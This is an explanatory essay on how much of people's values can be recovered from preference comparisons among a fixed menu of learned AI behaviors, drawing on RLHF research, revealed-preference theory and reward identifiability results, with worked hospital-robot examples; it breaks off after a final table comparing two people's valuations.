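# What human values can be recovered when choices come from a fixed menu of learned behaviors

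## Background: learning behaviors first and asking about values later

An AI system needs some account of what people want from it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, this is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or step. The agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Much of what people care about is hard to put into such a rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. They instead showed people two short clips of behavior at a time, asked which one they liked better, and fit a reward function to the answers.

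Christiano and colleagues asked their questions while the agent was still learning, so each batch of answers influenced the behavior that people saw next. Alternatively, a system can first learn a set of behaviors with no goal given. Its developers then freeze the set, and only afterward do people say which ones they prefer, so their answers can only select among behaviors the system has already learned. How much of what people value can such answers reveal, and which differences in values would stay hidden however many questions people were asked?

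In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of simulated robots exploring without a task. The model learned a family of behaviors, each selected by a list of numbers called a task vector. The researchers then froze the model and used 2,000 pairwise preferences to guide the search for the right vector. On a two-legged walker, this method averaged 533 points over four tasks, while the best of five rival methods averaged 254. However, the preferences came from a scripted program with access to the true scores, which stood in for a human.

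InstructGPT is the best-known case for language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text. They tuned it on answers that people had written. Contractors then ranked the tuned model's different responses to the same prompt, and those rankings supplied the reward for further training.

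Real systems only approximate the sequence of learning a fixed set of behaviors and then asking about values. InstructGPT's responses already reflected human values before any ranking began, because the model had been trained on the contractors' written answers. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) pre-trained a family of behaviors for a physical humanoid robot without specifying a task, but used recordings of human movement and penalties for unsafe motion to constrain those behaviors. Its users select a behavior with a reward, a target pose or a motion to copy, and answer no preference questions. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, language-model developers try to collect comparisons on the current model's own outputs, so the options change from one training round to the next.

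Learning first is appealing mostly because of how much computing and human judgment training can require. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one such unit is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second), while Ouyang and colleagues needed 4.9 for tuning on written answers and 60 for tuning on the learned reward. It makes sense to do the largest computation once and reuse the result. Human judgment is also scarce. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have a person score all of it. They managed with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

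Prices for a single human comparison vary. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated $1.30 to $1.55 based on 2022 costs, compared with about one cent for a comparison that language models generate and judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70 for a human comparison. Total costs grow quickly even at the lower prices, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one.

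### Behaviors, menus and feature totals

Suppose a hospital has a delivery robot that has learned three ways of doing its rounds. Each is a behavior, which the technical literature also calls a policy or a skill; for a language model, a behavior is a response. The menu is the set of behaviors people can choose from, and a preference query is a question about which of two or more of them a person prefers. A behavior's feature totals are the average amounts it produces of each measured quantity, here deliveries and minutes of loud noise. A nurse and a porter both count a delivery as worth one point, but the nurse subtracts 0.5 points for each noisy minute and the porter subtracts only 0.2.

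| Behavior | Deliveries per hour | Noisy minutes per hour | Value to the nurse | Value to the porter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The last two columns are weighted sums. The value of a behavior is the weight on each quantity times the total of that quantity, added up:

value = (weight on deliveries × deliveries) + (weight on noise × noisy minutes)

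Most research on this subject assumes some version of that formula. The assumption is nearly harmless when there is one feature for every possible situation. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) write expected reward as a sum over situations, multiplying the reward for each one by the share of time an agent spends in it. The weighted sum therefore leaves nothing out, as long as people value situations one at a time.

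Practical systems use far fewer features than that. Yang and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in the features their model has learned, and *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) builds on the same assumption. A short list of features can leave out something that matters. A robot that is loud for one minute in every hour has the same daily noise total as one that is silent except for 24 minutes starting at three in the morning. A formula that uses only the daily total values them equally, but a patient would not. Measuring night noise separately would fix this problem, but someone has to think of it first.

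### Hard comparisons and Boltzmann choice

The simplest model of an answer is the hard comparison, which is error-free and shows only which item is better. Hard comparisons cannot distinguish the nurse from the porter, since both rank A over B and B over C.

Most preference learning instead supposes that people make mistakes, and make more of them when two items are close in value. This is Boltzmann choice. For a pair of behaviors the formula is

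P(A over B) = exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)]

where β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the answers are coin flips, and as β grows they approach hard comparisons. Take β = 1. The nurse values A only half a point above B and so picks A about 62% of the time; between A and C the gap is two points, and the figure rises to 88%. The porter, with a gap of 1.4 points between A and B, picks A about 80% of the time.

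So error rates can distinguish two people whose error-free answers would be identical. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved a general form of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Boltzmann answers carry more information about a reward function than noiseless ones because they reveal the size of the gap as well as its direction. This extra information depends on the exact shape of the errors, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not provide it. Recovering the size of the gap also requires knowing β, because only β times the gap enters the formula. Someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly can therefore have the same error rates as someone with mild preferences who answers carefully.

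Christiano and colleagues took the formula from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 and likened it to chess ratings, but they added a 10% chance of a purely random answer because people still make some errors even when one item is far better. With that correction, the model predicts that people pick the better item at most 95% of the time. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) had people compare clips of simulated robots whose true scores the researchers knew, and the labels matched the scores less often as the two scores drew closer. This supports the general pattern the model predicts, with more errors when the options are closer in value, but it is weak evidence for the precise curve, which is used to convert error rates into strengths of preference.

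The same difficulty arises with any choice. If a person picks A over B, the choice is evidence that she values A more, provided she knows what she wants, understands both options and is trying to choose the better one. Without those assumptions, the choice is evidence of very little, because someone with exactly opposite values who always picked the worse option would make the same choices. Choice theorists state such assumptions as axioms, and reward learning researchers build them into a formula like the one above. Skalse and colleagues concede that their theorems hold only if the data come from the process that the learner assumes, and that people rarely behave in exactly that way.

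Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all the pairs of responses were alike, two different explanations would produce that rate. Every labeler might share one preference and act on it 84% of the time, in which case the minority answers are mistakes to average away. Or the labelers might never err, with 84% preferring one response and the rest sincerely preferring the other, in which case the minority answers reflect the values of a minority. Asking each labeler the same question several times would help distinguish these explanations.

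### Identification and estimation

If the nurse and the porter each choose between A and B a hundred times, then under Boltzmann choice the nurse will pick A about 62 times and the porter about 80 times. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, but with only ten choices each, it could easily hide the difference. This is an estimation problem, because the answers contain the information needed to tell the two people apart, and more answers make the difference easier to detect.

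Hard comparisons leave a different problem. Preferring A to B means that two extra deliveries outweigh three extra noisy minutes, so a noisy minute must count for less than two thirds of a delivery. Preferring B to C adds no further information. Any weight on noise below two thirds fits every possible answer on this menu, so the exact weight is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it.

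*A general theory of identification* (2020) traces the term "identifiability" to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 asked for a clear separation between limits that come from finite samples and limits that would remain with infinitely many observations. Collecting more data of the same sort does not reduce the second kind. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that only better data can help. For a menu, better data generally means a different item to ask about.

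Even ideal Boltzmann answers leave some facts about a person's values undetermined. Suppose that none of the three behaviors ever takes the robot into the intensive-care ward. One nurse would be appalled to find it there and another would not mind, but no query on the menu involves that ward. A difference between two people's values is invisible if it changes no answer to any query on the menu. We can use reward theory to calculate exactly which differences are invisible on a given menu.

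Software still has to settle on one reward function. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that comparisons do not determine a unique reward for each step, and adds a penalty that favors small, smoothly changing rewards. The penalty is sensible engineering, but where the comparisons leave the reward undetermined, the result reflects the designers' preference for smoothness and should not be read as a finding about the person who answered.

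### Three things one might want from the answers

Whether an unidentified value matters depends on how the answers will be used. The least demanding use is to pick the best item on the menu. The nurse and the porter can share a robot because both want A, so it doesn't matter that we don't know how much weight they give to noise. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. With hard comparisons, two questions are enough to find the best of three items, and one question fewer than the number of items is always enough.

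If the robot fails at this aim, it runs B for someone who would have preferred A. Asking more questions usually fixes this, but it does not fix a poor menu. Lambert notes that the response people choose is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that every response on offer may be wrong. It can be hard to tell from the results which of the two problems occurred. When Yang and colleagues had their model steer a simulated point to a goal, the frozen version averaged a score of 69, and a version they retrained with the preferences averaged 571. The scores alone do not show whether the frozen version lacked a good behavior or the search missed one that was there.

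Ranking the whole menu takes more queries than finding the favorite. The full ranking matters when the favorite drops out, say because building work closes the corridor that A uses, or when several people have to compromise on a second choice. Skalse and colleagues add that training methods often miss the best policy, so it may be prudent to get the order of the others right as well. Comparing A with B and A with C is enough to identify A as the favorite, but it leaves the order of B and C unknown. If the learner wrongly guesses that C is second, the mistake does no damage until A becomes unavailable. With three items, one more query comparing B with C completes the ranking. A model that selects behaviors by task vector has far too many items for anyone to compare pair by pair, so a full ranking there relies on the weighted-sum assumption.

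The most ambitious aim is to learn values that carry over to behaviors not on the menu. Suppose the hospital buys a faster robot with a behavior D that makes 14 deliveries an hour and 14 minutes of noise. D is worth 7 points to the nurse, less than A, and 11.2 points to the porter, well above A. A learner that had only their hard comparisons, which are all correct and the same for both people, would have to recommend the same behavior to both. It would be wrong about one of them, despite a perfect record on the old menu. Skalse and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a reward function learned in one environment is used in another whose reachable situations are very different. They conclude that no guarantee is possible there, and that what the system treats as valuable depends mostly on the built-in biases of its learning algorithm.

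In practice, learned preferences sometimes generalize. InstructGPT followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about computer code, although both were rare in its tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated this with hand-picked prompts and did not measure how often it happened. They also observed that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages.

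## What choice theory allows us to infer from a menu

How far a learned preference carries over to new behaviors depends on what the answers established about the old ones, a problem economists have long studied. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rid consumer theory of utility, an unobservable inner quantity that shoppers supposedly maximize. He replaced it with a condition on purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. Samuelson required only that she never reveal the opposite preference at other prices.

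Samuelson's theory was meant to do away with utility, but it became a method for inferring it. In 1948 he wrote only that a consumer reveals her preference pattern "if there is such a consistent pattern". Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, recount how Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's consistency condition in 1950 from pairs of purchases to chains of any length. Houthakker then proved that a shopper who satisfies the extended version behaves exactly as if she were maximizing a utility function.

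### The weak axiom, contraction and expansion

Samuelson wrote about prices and incomes, but his condition makes sense for any menu. In *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, Border (2012) counts four ways of reading it. Under the most common one, the weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who chooses x from a menu that also contains y never chooses y and rejects x from another menu that contains both. If the nurse picks behavior A from the hospital robot's menu of A, B and C, the axiom rules out her picking B over A when C is unavailable.

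Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that the weak axiom is equivalent to two simpler conditions combined. Under condition alpha, the contraction condition, a person who chooses an item from a menu still chooses it when other items are removed. Under condition beta, the expansion condition, if she would choose either of two items from a menu, then when more items are added, both remain acceptable or neither does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some friends cannot decide between two restaurants within walking distance, and then discover that they have a car. Under beta, they can choose somewhere farther away or remain torn between the two, but having a car can't be what makes them prefer one nearby restaurant to the other.

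Write C(S) for the set of items a person would be willing to choose from menu S, and let S be part of a larger menu T. The conditions are then:

alpha: if x is in S and in C(T), then x is in C(S)

beta: if x and y are both in C(S), then x is in C(T) exactly when y is in C(T)

Beta matters only where there are ties. As Dean (2015) points out in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, alpha is enough by itself if a person always has a strict favorite and we know their choice from every menu. Sen himself later objected that sensible people can have good reasons to break both conditions, and experiments with decoy options have found ordinary consumers breaking them. For now, we will assume that people satisfy both, because a fixed menu limits what we can infer even then.

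### One ranking behind all the choices

In 1959 Kenneth Arrow applied the weak axiom to every finite menu, not only to a consumer's budgets. He found that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if a single ranking explains all of them, a result that Schenone (2023) calls foundational in economics. The ranking must be complete, meaning that it covers every pair of items, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. It explains the choices if the person always chooses whatever ranks highest among the available items.

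The main step of the proof shows that preferences are transitive. Suppose a person with no ties picks x over y, and y over z. When all three are on offer, she cannot choose y, because she picks x over y, and she cannot choose z, because she picks y over z. So she chooses x, and by alpha she still chooses x when y is removed. She therefore picks x over z, as transitivity requires.

That step uses a choice from three items, and Sen found that we only need to observe choices from pairs and triples. For a menu of five behaviors, that is 20 of the 26 submenus with at least two items, but for a menu of twenty it is only 1,330 of more than a million.

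Without the triples, an inconsistent person can satisfy both alpha and beta. In Dean's example, someone picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. No ranking could produce these choices, but they violate neither condition, because alpha and beta only compare menus when one contains the other, and none of these three does. Adding the menu of all three items reveals the inconsistency, since whichever item she picks from it, she rejects in one of the pairs. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, quotes the philosopher Hans Herzberger's complaint about choices that count as rational only because some menus were not observed.

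When some menus are missing, we have to look for cycles. Bossert and Suzumura report that a ranking explains the choices on any collection of menus exactly when they satisfy a version of Houthakker's chain condition. If a chain of choices leads from x down to z, the person must never choose z while rejecting x. This is the relevant test for preference datasets, which often consist only of pairs, but some data pass it automatically. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's responses could not have produced a cycle among the responses to one prompt, because they gave their answers as a ranking.

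Sydney Afriat worked out the corresponding test for shopping data in 1967. The data are a finite list of observations, each with the prices p and the basket x that the shopper bought. If another basket would have cost no more, the basket she bought is at least as good. If the other would have cost strictly less, the basket she bought is strictly better, as long as she could always have spent the change on something she liked. She fails if a chain of these comparisons runs from one basket to a second, while the second is strictly better than the first. Afriat proved that she passes exactly when we can give each observation a utility U and a positive number λ, roughly the value of an extra dollar, so that for all observations i and j

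U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j p_j · (x_i − x_j)

The dot means that we multiply each price by the matching quantity and add up.

A shopper buys two loaves and four pints of milk when a loaf costs $1 and a pint $2. The next week the prices swap, and she buys four loaves and two pints. She spends $10 each week, although the other week's basket would have cost her $8, so her choices fail the revealed-preference test for consistency.

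Few menus of behaviors come with prices, but Afriat's theorem still shows a limit on inferring values from choices. If any such utility function fits a shopper's purchases, so does a concave one, in which each further increase of the same size adds no more utility than the one before. A finite list of purchases therefore cannot show that the shopper's real utility is not concave.

Ties also make preferences hard to infer. We usually see only the one item a person picked, and Dean observes that someone indifferent between all the items could have made any series of picks. We can assume that people are never indifferent, but sometimes they are, for instance about the color of a screwdriver's handle. A person may also be unable to compare two items, which is different from finding them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* describes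 a way to separate the two cases by making one item slightly better. If the nurse is indifferent between two behaviors, adding one extra delivery to one of them should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she probably finds them incomparable.

### Counting with five behaviors

Suppose the robot has learned five behaviors, and the nurse has one strict ranking of them and never errs. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rankings. (For populations, economists use random utility models, in which rankings vary from person to person.)

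| What the nurse has answered | Rankings still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 |
| Her favorite of the five | 24 |
| Also her favorite of the other four | 6 |
| Also her favorite of the other three | 2 |
| Also which of the last two she prefers | 1 |
| Instead, all ten pairs | 1 |

A single choice from the full menu of five behaviors shows which one the person ranks first but not how they rank the other four, so 24 rankings remain possible. Four choices recover the whole ranking if we remove each chosen behavior before asking again. Choices from each of the ten possible pairs also recover it.

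The ten pairs also let us check whether someone's choices fit a ranking. There are 1,024 ways to answer them, and only 120 fit a ranking, so someone who answered by flipping coins would pass about 12% of the time. Working down the menu doesn't allow this check, because each of its 120 possible sets of answers matches a different ranking, so even random answers would always pass.

A sixth behavior that the robot never learned could rank above all five, below all five, or in any of the four gaps between them. All six places fit every answer the nurse gave, so asking her the same ten questions again would not eliminate any of them. If she could compare the sixth behavior with the others, three well-chosen comparisons would be enough to place it. With five missing behaviors instead of one, 30,240 rankings of all ten agree with her complete and correct ranking of the menu.

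### Why consistent answers do not vouch for the menu

If the nurse's answers contain no cycles and satisfy alpha and beta, the system may have learned how she ranks these five behaviors, but her consistency is not evidence that any of them is what she wants.

Suppose she has a single ranking of everything a robot could do, and her favorite is something this robot never learned. Removing the behaviors that are not on the menu still leaves a ranking, so she passes all the tests. She would also pass if her favorite were on the menu, so passing gives us no reason to believe that it is. The same argument applies if she thinks all five behaviors are dreadful.

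Alpha does not help either, because it only constrains choices when the menu shrinks. An option chosen from a large menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it, but an option chosen from a small menu may be rejected once the menu grows. Consistent choices also need not be sensible. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who takes $2 over $1,001 and $1,001 over $1, and whose choices are still consistent.

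Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the nurse has a preference about a behavior that nobody can offer her. Some treat preferences as only a summary of the choices people make or would make. Others regard them as states of mind. One of their arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people seem to have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as winning one lottery prize or another. The nurse may already have a place for the sixth behavior in her ranking if preferences are states of mind, but if they only summarize choices, its place depends on what she would do if someone offered it. In both cases, we cannot infer that place from her answers about the other five.

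### What lotteries add

Choices between guaranteed items reveal only the order in which a person ranks them, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that choices between lotteries reveal more. The robot can easily run a lottery over behaviors by drawing one at random each morning, with probabilities that everyone knows.

The theorem assumes that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign each item a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Only the zero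 point and unit of that scale are arbitrary.

To find the numbers, give the best item 1 and the worst 0. Then look for the lottery between those two that the person finds exactly as good as the item in question. Assume the nurse and the porter judge lotteries by the average of the values in the earlier table. For the nurse, B gets

(7.5 − 6.0) / (8.0 − 6.0) = 0.75

For the porter, the same calculation gives 1.8 / 3.2, or about 0.56. We can now tell the nurse and the porter apart with one question, answered without error. Would you rather have B for certain, or a 65% chance of A and otherwise C? The nurse takes B and the porter takes the lottery, although they rank A, B and C the same way.

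Lotteries can therefore recover strengths of preference without Boltzmann choice and its assumptions about errors, but they require other assumptions, such as the independence axiom, which people in experiments often violate. The numbers also reflect both how much someone likes an item and how she feels about risk. A nurse who hates risk might give B a high number even if she thinks it only slightly better than C.

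We also can't tell from the numbers whether the menu is any good, because the best item gets 1 and the worst gets 0 whether the menu is good or bad. Lotteries over A, B and C never include behavior D, which needs the faster robot, so any value for D fits all the answers.

We can infer a value for D if we also assume that the weighted sum of deliveries and noise captures everything that matters. The nurse's 0.75 then fixes her weight on noise at 0.5, and the porter's number fixes his at 0.2. The lotteries supply only these weights, so extending the conclusion to a new behavior depends on the weighted-sum assumption. If D also takes the robot into the intensive-care ward, we know nothing about the value of that part.

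### Recovering a preference from finite data

Real experiments collect a limited number of comparisons, some of them mistaken. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) studied when such data are enough to learn a person's preference over an entire space of alternatives, including ones the person never saw. In their setup, an experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, one pair of alternatives after another. Their result seems at first to avoid the problem of the sixth behavior.

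It rests on three assumptions, starting with a space in which it makes sense for alternatives to be close to one another, like the settings on a speed dial. (The technical conditions are that the space is locally compact, separable and completely metrizable.)

Bob's preference must also belong to a closed class of continuous, locally strict preferences. A preference is locally strict if, for any pair in which Bob likes x no less than y, he strictly prefers some x′ to some y′, where x′ can be as near to x, and y′ as near to y, as we choose. This rules out broad regions of indifference. Because the class is closed, a sequence of preferences in it cannot converge to one outside it.

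The last assumption is that the alternatives Alice uses in the experiment are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to every point in the space, and that she eventually compares every pair of them.

Suppose that after each answer Alice picks a preference in the class that fits all the answers so far. Chambers and colleagues proved that her picks converge to the same preference no matter which fitting ones she chooses. If Bob makes mistakes, she instead draws the alternatives at random from the whole space and picks the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. Her estimates still converge to his true preference, as long as ties almost never come up and he chooses the better alternative more than half the time. She does not need to know how his error rate depends on the gap in value between the alternatives, as she would under Boltzmann choice.

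An example in the same paper shows why the closed class matters. Bob chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and prefers larger ones. Alice asks him to compare as many numbers as she likes but never offers 0. However many answers she gets, they also fit a preference that rates 0 as highly as 1, with ratings that fall steeply just above 0 and then rise steadily. More answers confine the fall to numbers closer to 0 but never rule it out. So even though Alice offers numbers arbitrarily close to 0, she can't learn that 0 is Bob's least favorite unless she excludes such preferences in advance.

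A finite menu that never grows does not satisfy these assumptions. Five behaviors are not dense in the space of everything a robot might do. Alice never offers anything from whole regions of that space, and Chambers and colleagues note that, for general classes of preferences, what she learns elsewhere does not determine Bob's preferences there. If we instead treat the five behaviors as the entire space, with no behavior close to any other, local strictness fails. It requires a strict preference arbitrarily near each pair (x, x), but the only pair that close is (x, x) itself, and Bob cannot strictly prefer x to x. The ten pairs still determine the ranking of the five behaviors if there are no ties, but we have no theorem for inferring Bob's preferences beyond them.

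A fixed menu can be infinite. The frozen model of Yang and colleagues contains a continuous family of behaviors, one for each task vector. If the queries spread densely through that family and the other assumptions hold, a learner could recover people's ranking of the whole family while showing them only some of it. This would help anyone who wants to rank the menu, but the learner would find out nothing new about how people rank behaviors outside it.

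Chambers and colleagues describe one case in which data from a small region reveal preferences over a much larger one. If Bob's preferences satisfy the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, comparisons among lotteries in a small region can be enough to recover his preferences over all lotteries with the same prizes. The region must be full-dimensional, so its lotteries vary the chance of every prize. If a prize has no chance in any of the lotteries, we can't infer from the data how much Bob values it.

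### When people overlook part of the menu

So far, we have taken the choice of x from a menu to mean that x is at least as good as everything else on it. Dean doubts this. When he buys a bottle in a large wine shop, it is almost certainly not his favorite there, because he has not looked at every bottle.

Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, measured how much we can still infer. They started from a 2012 model by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues, in which a person considers only part of a menu and picks the best item she considers. The model's only restriction on her attention is that removing an item she ignored does not change what she considers.

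Suppose someone picks x from {x, z}, x from {x, y, w}, and y from {y, w}. If she noticed every option, x is her favorite of the four. Under the 2012 model, we learn nothing about her preferences, because she may have noticed only the item she picked each time. We can infer preferences under this model only when someone's choices don't all fit one ranking. If removing y makes her stop choosing x, she must have noticed y and liked x better.

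Freer and Nosratabadi then also assumed that people consider at least two items before they choose. In the example, this implies that x beats z and y beats w. We also know that x beats y or w, though not which. If x beats y, it also beats w, because y beats w. So x beats w in either case. Since x beats both z and w, it is the person's first or second choice.

The researchers applied both models to an earlier experiment with ten options, which give 45 possible comparisons per person. The subjects had chosen from only some of the 1,013 possible menus. Under the 2012 model, they could recover no preferences for 63% of the subjects, and an average of about one comparison per person. Under the stricter model, they recovered at least five comparisons for every subject and nine on average, about a third of what full attention would have revealed.

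Fewer than 1% of the subjects who fit the 2012 model failed to fit the stricter one, which Freer and Nosratabadi take as a sign that the extra assumption barely worsens the fit. It also means that these choices barely test the assumption. The additional comparisons come mostly from assuming that people looked at two items, which the data alone could not have shown. Even with full attention, gaps in the menus leave the order of items that a person never chose unidentified.

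Pairwise queries avoid most of this difficulty. Anyone who considers at least two items will consider everything in a menu of two. In Tyson's theory, people notice fewer of their own preferences as menus grow, and they notice in a small menu any preference between its items that they would notice in a larger menu containing it. Their choices from pairs then reveal every preference they would act on in a larger menu. Two short clips of a robot, or two responses to the same prompt, are also easy enough to examine properly. However, comparing every pair takes 45 questions for ten behaviors and 499,500 for a thousand.

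## What reward theory shows: value differences that cancel on a fixed menu

Suppose someone does answer all 499,500 questions about a thousand behaviors, many times each. Choice theory treats the behaviors as unrelated items, so we could rank the thousand but would learn nothing about any others. Reward theory assumes that a behavior is worth the sum of what happens along the way, so an answer about one behavior also gives us information about others that share some of its steps. How much we learn depends on which comparisons people can make, and the best case is that they can make all of them.

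### When people can compare every course of action

Skalse and colleagues worked out, for each kind of answer, which reward functions would fit unlimited data equally well. Their agent moves between a finite number of situations and earns a reward at each step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A complete run is an endless series of steps from a starting situation, and a clip is a finite piece of a run.

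| Unlimited answers of this kind | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of clips (Theorem 3.8) | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete runs (Theorem 3.9) | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach; potential shaping |
| Hard comparisons of clips (Theorem 3.10) | Rewards for impossible steps; the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and sign |
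| Hard comparisons of complete runs (Theorem 3.11) | At least unreachable steps, potential shaping and scale |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete runs (Theorem 3.12) | Exactly unreachable steps, potential shaping and scale |

The proof of Theorem 3.8 uses clips of a single step. Let P be the probability that a person prefers a clip of one step to an empty clip in which nothing happens. The empty clip is worth zero, so

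reward for the step = (1/β) × log[P / (1 − P)]

If she prefers the step 88% of the time and β is 1, the step is worth 2 points. Repeating this for every possible step recovers the whole reward function.

Complete runs reveal less because of potential shaping. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), with the same number for every starting situation, and add this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

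γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a complete run, the additions cancel except for a constant shared by every run. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 4 whenever a delivery robot is carrying a parcel and 0 otherwise. Picking up the parcel adds 3.6 points, each further step of carrying it subtracts 0.4, and handing it over subtracts 4. For a robot that starts empty-handed, these changes sum to zero with discounting, whether it delivers the parcel promptly, late or never. Comparisons of complete runs therefore can't reveal the changes, but comparisons that include a clip ending just after the pickup can.

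Hard comparisons reveal more in some environments than in others. If the robot can run only one errand, rewards of 1 and 2 for two errands lead to the same answers as rewards of 1 and 50. If it can repeat errands, people can compare two runs of the lower-reward errand with one run of the other, and their answers begin to narrow down the ratio between the rewards. Boltzmann answers reveal the size of the gap even without repetition, because their error rates depend on it.

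The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. The robot should give up the small errand for a 10% chance at the large one if the large one is worth 50, but not if it is worth 2. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied are enough to compute the best policy for a fixed environment, but that hard comparisons are not, for this reason.

By Theorem 4.2, wherever a change in the environment alters the probabilities, we can pick any new average reward and some reward function will give it while still fitting all the old averages. Suppose a robot that enters a corridor gets through 90% of the time and finds it blocked otherwise. One reward function gives 1 point for getting through and 0 for a blocked corridor, while another gives 0 and 9. Entering the corridor is worth 0.9 points on average under both. If building work then blocks the corridor half the time,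 the averages become 0.5 and 4.5.

This applies to data that depend on rewards only through such averages, including demonstrations and comparisons between whole behaviors judged by their average results. People who watch individual runs can see whether the corridor was blocked, so their answers distinguish the two reward functions. The problem also disappears if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, not on what happens next.

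All these results assume that people can compare any possible run or clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly requires an infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons in its definition of an identifiable preference model. Skalse and colleagues leave restricted comparisons, such as those with limits on clip length, to later work. A fixed menu usually restricts comparisons much more than a limit on clip length does.

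### What cancels on a fixed menu

Write φ(x) for the list of feature totals of behavior x, and w for the list of a person's weights. The behavior's value is then the weighted sum w · φ(x). Under Boltzmann choice with a known β, the chance that she picks x over y depends only on

w · (φ(x) − φ(y))

Now take a second person whose weights are w + v. The two people answer this query in the same way exactly when

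v · (φ(x) − φ(y)) = 0

In geometric terms, v is orthogonal to the difference in feature totals. If this holds for every pair on the menu, no query can distinguish these people, so v is an invisible difference. Otherwise, enough answers about a pair for which it fails will reveal the difference in values.

A menu of k items has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, but we can build all their differences from the k − 1 differences between one fixed item and each of the others. We can therefore learn a person's weights along at most k − 1 independent directions. With n features, at least n − (k − 1) directions stay invisible. For example, if there is one feature for each of 10,000 situations and the menu has 50 behaviors, we can learn the weights along at most 49 directions, and at least 9,951 stay invisible. Offering three or more items at once does not help, because Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the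 differences between the items' values.

Lotteries over the menu add no directions either. If two lotteries give item i the probabilities p_i and q_i, their average feature totals differ by

Σ (p_i − q_i) φ(x_i)

Each set of probabilities adds up to one, so the coefficients p_i − q_i add up to zero, and the result is again a combination of differences between items. Lotteries therefore show strengths of preference only along directions the menu already covers.

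Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a closely related result for a learner that uses a set of Boltzmann comparisons to pick the best action in each situation. Suppose the difference between two available actions lies outside the span of the compared differences, meaning that scaling and adding them cannot produce it. Then a second set of weights fits the data just as well, and no algorithm can bring its expected loss to zero under both sets. If every difference lies inside the span, the expected loss of their algorithm shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate.

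The compared differences can come from different situations. With language models, two responses to one prompt reveal at most one direction, but pairs for thousands of prompts can reveal thousands, provided that people apply the same weights throughout. How much can be recovered still depends on which comparisons the data include. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore advises against treating a learned reward as a measure of welfare unless there are further grounds for doing so.

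### Two people who give the same answers

In an invented example, a robot has learned a slow, a medium and a fast delivery round. Ada and Ben judge each round by its deliveries, noisy minutes and pedestrians forced aside. Ada's weights on these three features are (1, −0.5, 0), so she doesn't care about the pedestrians. Ben's are (2, −0.5, −2), so he values deliveries twice as much as Ada does and subtracts two points for every pedestrian forced aside.

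| Behavior | Deliveries | Noisy minutes | Pedestrians forced aside | Value to Ada | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow round | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Medium round | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fast round | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Polite round (not on the menu) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 |

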